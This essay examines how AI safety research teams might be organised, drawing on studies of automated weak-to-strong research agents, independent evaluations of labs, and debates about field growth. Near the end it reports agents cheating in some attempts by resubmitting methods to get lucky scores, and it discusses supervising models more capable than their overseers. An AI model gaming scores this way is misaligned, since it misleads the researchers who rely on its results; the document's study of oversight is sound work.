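In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more intelligent than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about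 $18,000, including compute. A lab could run about 16 projects of that size for the $300,000 that a researcher costs.

In Chen and his co-authors' study, the agents' best methods also beat every idea from the 28 experienced researchers, after about six hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck.

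Agents are good value only for work that can be scored reliably. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and his co-authors had more success with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker Claude model closed 65% of the early version's safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The test covered only the ten failures that the researchers already knew how to measure.

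### Developmental and exploratory safety work

What a new recruit adds to a safety team depends on whether they do developmental or exploratory work. Developmental work applies and extends existing methods, for example by evaluating each new model, monitoring its use and maintaining safeguards. Exploratory work looks for new methods, such as a reliable way to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors.

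The amount of developmental work depends largely on how many models a lab releases, and each round may take more effort than the last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test for are getting harder to measure. Their update for a single quarter lists 11 contributors. People can divide much of this work by type of test or by model, so λ may be close to 1 as long as the parts stay separate. Shared tools and specialised roles then save time, which favours a large group.

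In exploratory work, extra people help mainly if they try something different. Wen and colleagues started each of nine agents on a different research direction and let another group choose freely. The group that chose freely soon converged on a few approaches, while the group with different starting directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. Human researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could converge in the same way.

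The evidence is mixed, however. Chen and his co-authors gave five agents different starting ideas from human researchers, but this didn't improve the results. Agents that explored more widely didn't score higher either. Sharing results did seem to help. When they removed the forum where agents could read one another's findings, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%, though each condition was run only once. Assigning teams different directions but letting them share results would be a sensible way to organise exploratory work. It would take few extra resources, and the worst result in either study was that it made no difference.

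| Work | Main kind | What limits it | Organisation that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating evaluations on each new model | Developmental | Number of models and time before release | A large group with shared tools and a team for each type of test |
| Monitoring and safeguards | Developmental | Number of products and attackers | Permanent specialised teams that work with product engineers |
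| Designing new evaluations | Exploratory | Deciding what to measure | A small team independent of the people who train the model |
| Finding new alignment methods | Exploratory | Ideas, judgment and large experiments | Several small teams from mixed fields, with different starting points |

The last column is an inference, since no study has compared these arrangements in safety teams. The categories also overlap. An exploratory team that finds a good safeguard creates developmental work for others, who have to test it, adapt it and run it on every model.

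Routine evaluations and exploratory research compete for the same people. Wen and colleagues point out that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgment. If releases become more frequent and the staff doesn't grow, researchers will probably cut exploratory work first, because it has no deadline. Hiring people or running agents to do routine evaluations may therefore be a good way to get more exploratory research, even if none of them has an original idea.

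### The case for several independent groups

Some safety work combines other people's results into one judgment about whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A lab that wrongly treated the tests as independent could be badly overconfident.

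Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents will make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Human researchers share biases too, so a tenth team that uses the same methods as the other nine adds little evidence, however able its members. A less productive team may add a lot if it starts from different assumptions.

Separate groups inside a lab can provide some of this independence, but they share an employer that wants to release its models. Outside groups can disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time.

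An outside group doesn't need to be large to do this. According to Lorica, a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment that accompanied the review and interviewed about 15 employees. The team needed access, and Anthropic controlled what it could publish, but METR had negotiated the right to say whether the company had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If a lab can't find good recruits, or if its own staff all think alike, it could spend some of its money on giving outsiders this kind of access.

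Outside groups are less independent than they look if they recruit from the same small community as the lab. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who compares the suspicion outsiders feel to the suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers from other fields might be a more useful check than another group with the same training and funders. A lab that hires away an outside evaluator's staff also weakens that evaluator as a check and adds nobody to the field.

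### Rapid growth, selective hiring or new organisations?

Advocates of rapid growth point to the amount of work to be done. Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that making superintelligence safe might take an enormous amount of work, and that people might have to do it fast. It favors automating the research, but its argument also supports hiring as long as people have to direct and check the AI agents.

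In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader argues that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Another comment compares the analysis's count of about 600 people in technical AI safety with about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The figures for those two projects are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search.

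The comparison best supports large teams for projects with a clear goal. The genome researchers knew what a finished result would look like, so about 20 centres could share the work. The same comment gives Newton's law of gravitation as a project that needed one person. The comparison therefore supports enlarging the teams that run evaluations more than it supports enlarging the search for new methods.

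One argument for small, selective teams is that a bad hire can do harm beyond the wasted salary in exploratory work, which is hard to check. A colleague can repeat a standard test that a weak recruit ran badly, but if the recruit wrongly concludes that a safeguard will still work on a much more capable model, nobody may notice until the lab relies on it.

Adding teams may also do little to shorten a long search. Suppose each team follows its own approach, can't speed up the others, and succeeds after five to 15 years, with every length equally likely. One team would take ten years on average. The first of four teams would succeed after an average of seven years, the first of nine after six and the first of 19 after five and a half. No number of teams could bring the average below five. However, real approaches often fail, and then extra teams help much more, because they raise the chance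 that at least one succeeds.

The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) argues that the field needs more people to start organisations. Its author works at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The number of researchers the programme places grows by about 25% a year, which would multiply it sixfold in eight years. The author wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times in that period, which would require growth of 33 to 78% a year. The author considers adding one person at a time too slow and favours founders because they can create organisations that recruit and train many others.

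The essay adds that potential founders take research jobs instead because those bring more status and often more pay. Cook and colleagues' survey of British biology laboratories gives the argument some support, since a new group head was associated with about five times as many papers as a new group member. Customers might also fund new safety organisations. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares these organisations with cybersecurity firms, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow.

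In the comments on the founders essay, one critic agrees that more people should start organisations but rejects the claim that the field can't grow otherwise, since large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb many recruits. The critic adds that the market doesn't reward reducing catastrophic risk, so a founder without a good understanding of the problem may end up selling training tools to the labs. This objection about the market is stronger against companies that need customers than against groups funded by grants.

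In the same discussion, the essay's author argues that programmes can keep their standards high as they expand. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test all improved. The critic replies that an influx of ambitious applicants makes good ones harder to identify, and that the typical participant has become worse at thinking about the risks of AI. The falling acceptance rate doesn't show whether growth lowers quality, because it depends on how many people apply.

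Both sides agree that participants now do more experiments and less theory. The author considers this an improvement, while the critic thinks it mostly prepares people for industry jobs. Part of their disagreement is over what makes a good safety researcher. A lab that needs people to run experiments can probably hire quickly without lowering its standards, but a lab that needs people to judge which problems matter will find far fewer suitable applicants in the same pool.

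### What does not carry over from science to safety teams?

Citations are an imperfect measure of a safety team's work because they count use by other authors, and the team's job is to reduce risk. Wen and colleagues' method did very well in their experiments before they tried it on a production model, and a paper about it could have collected many citations without making the company's models any safer. An engineer who repairs a monitoring system may reduce risk without publishing anything. Gan notes that an advance in safety can also make models more capable, so its net effect may be hard to judge.

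Disruption can also be a drawback. When a lab replaces a safeguard it has tested for two years, much of what it learned about how that safeguard fails no longer applies. A safety team may therefore have good reason to prefer extending a trusted method.

**Secrecy.** Studies of science depend on published papers, but much of what a safety team learns stays inside the company. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. When labs keep results private, rivals may run the same safety experiment without knowing it, so λ for the whole field could be lower than in open science. Recruits also can't learn a lab's unpublished methods before joining, which makes their first months less productive.

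**Deadlines.** In the disruption studies, small teams' papers took ten years or more to show their advantage, but a lab may release several models in a year. Brooks's law suggests that recruits who join just before a release may delay it, so the lab has to hire before the need is obvious. In Gan's model, early safety research is also worth more because its findings lower the risk at every later stage.

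**AI agents.** The number of authors on a paper no longer shows how much labour went into it. In the study by Chen et al., three people ran teams of agents that tried 1,601 methods. Dividing roles among agents may help, as it does among people. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote GPU programs with 1.9 to 27.5% lower latency than those written by agents working independently. Nobody knows whether such gains extend to problems without a clear score.

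People still have to check the agents. Chen and his co-authors detected cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. Wen and colleagues found that checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising their own would have. As long as that remains true, one researcher can direct much more work than before. If future agents produce arguments that people can't follow, a shortage of people able to check them could limit a safety team more than a shortage of ideas.
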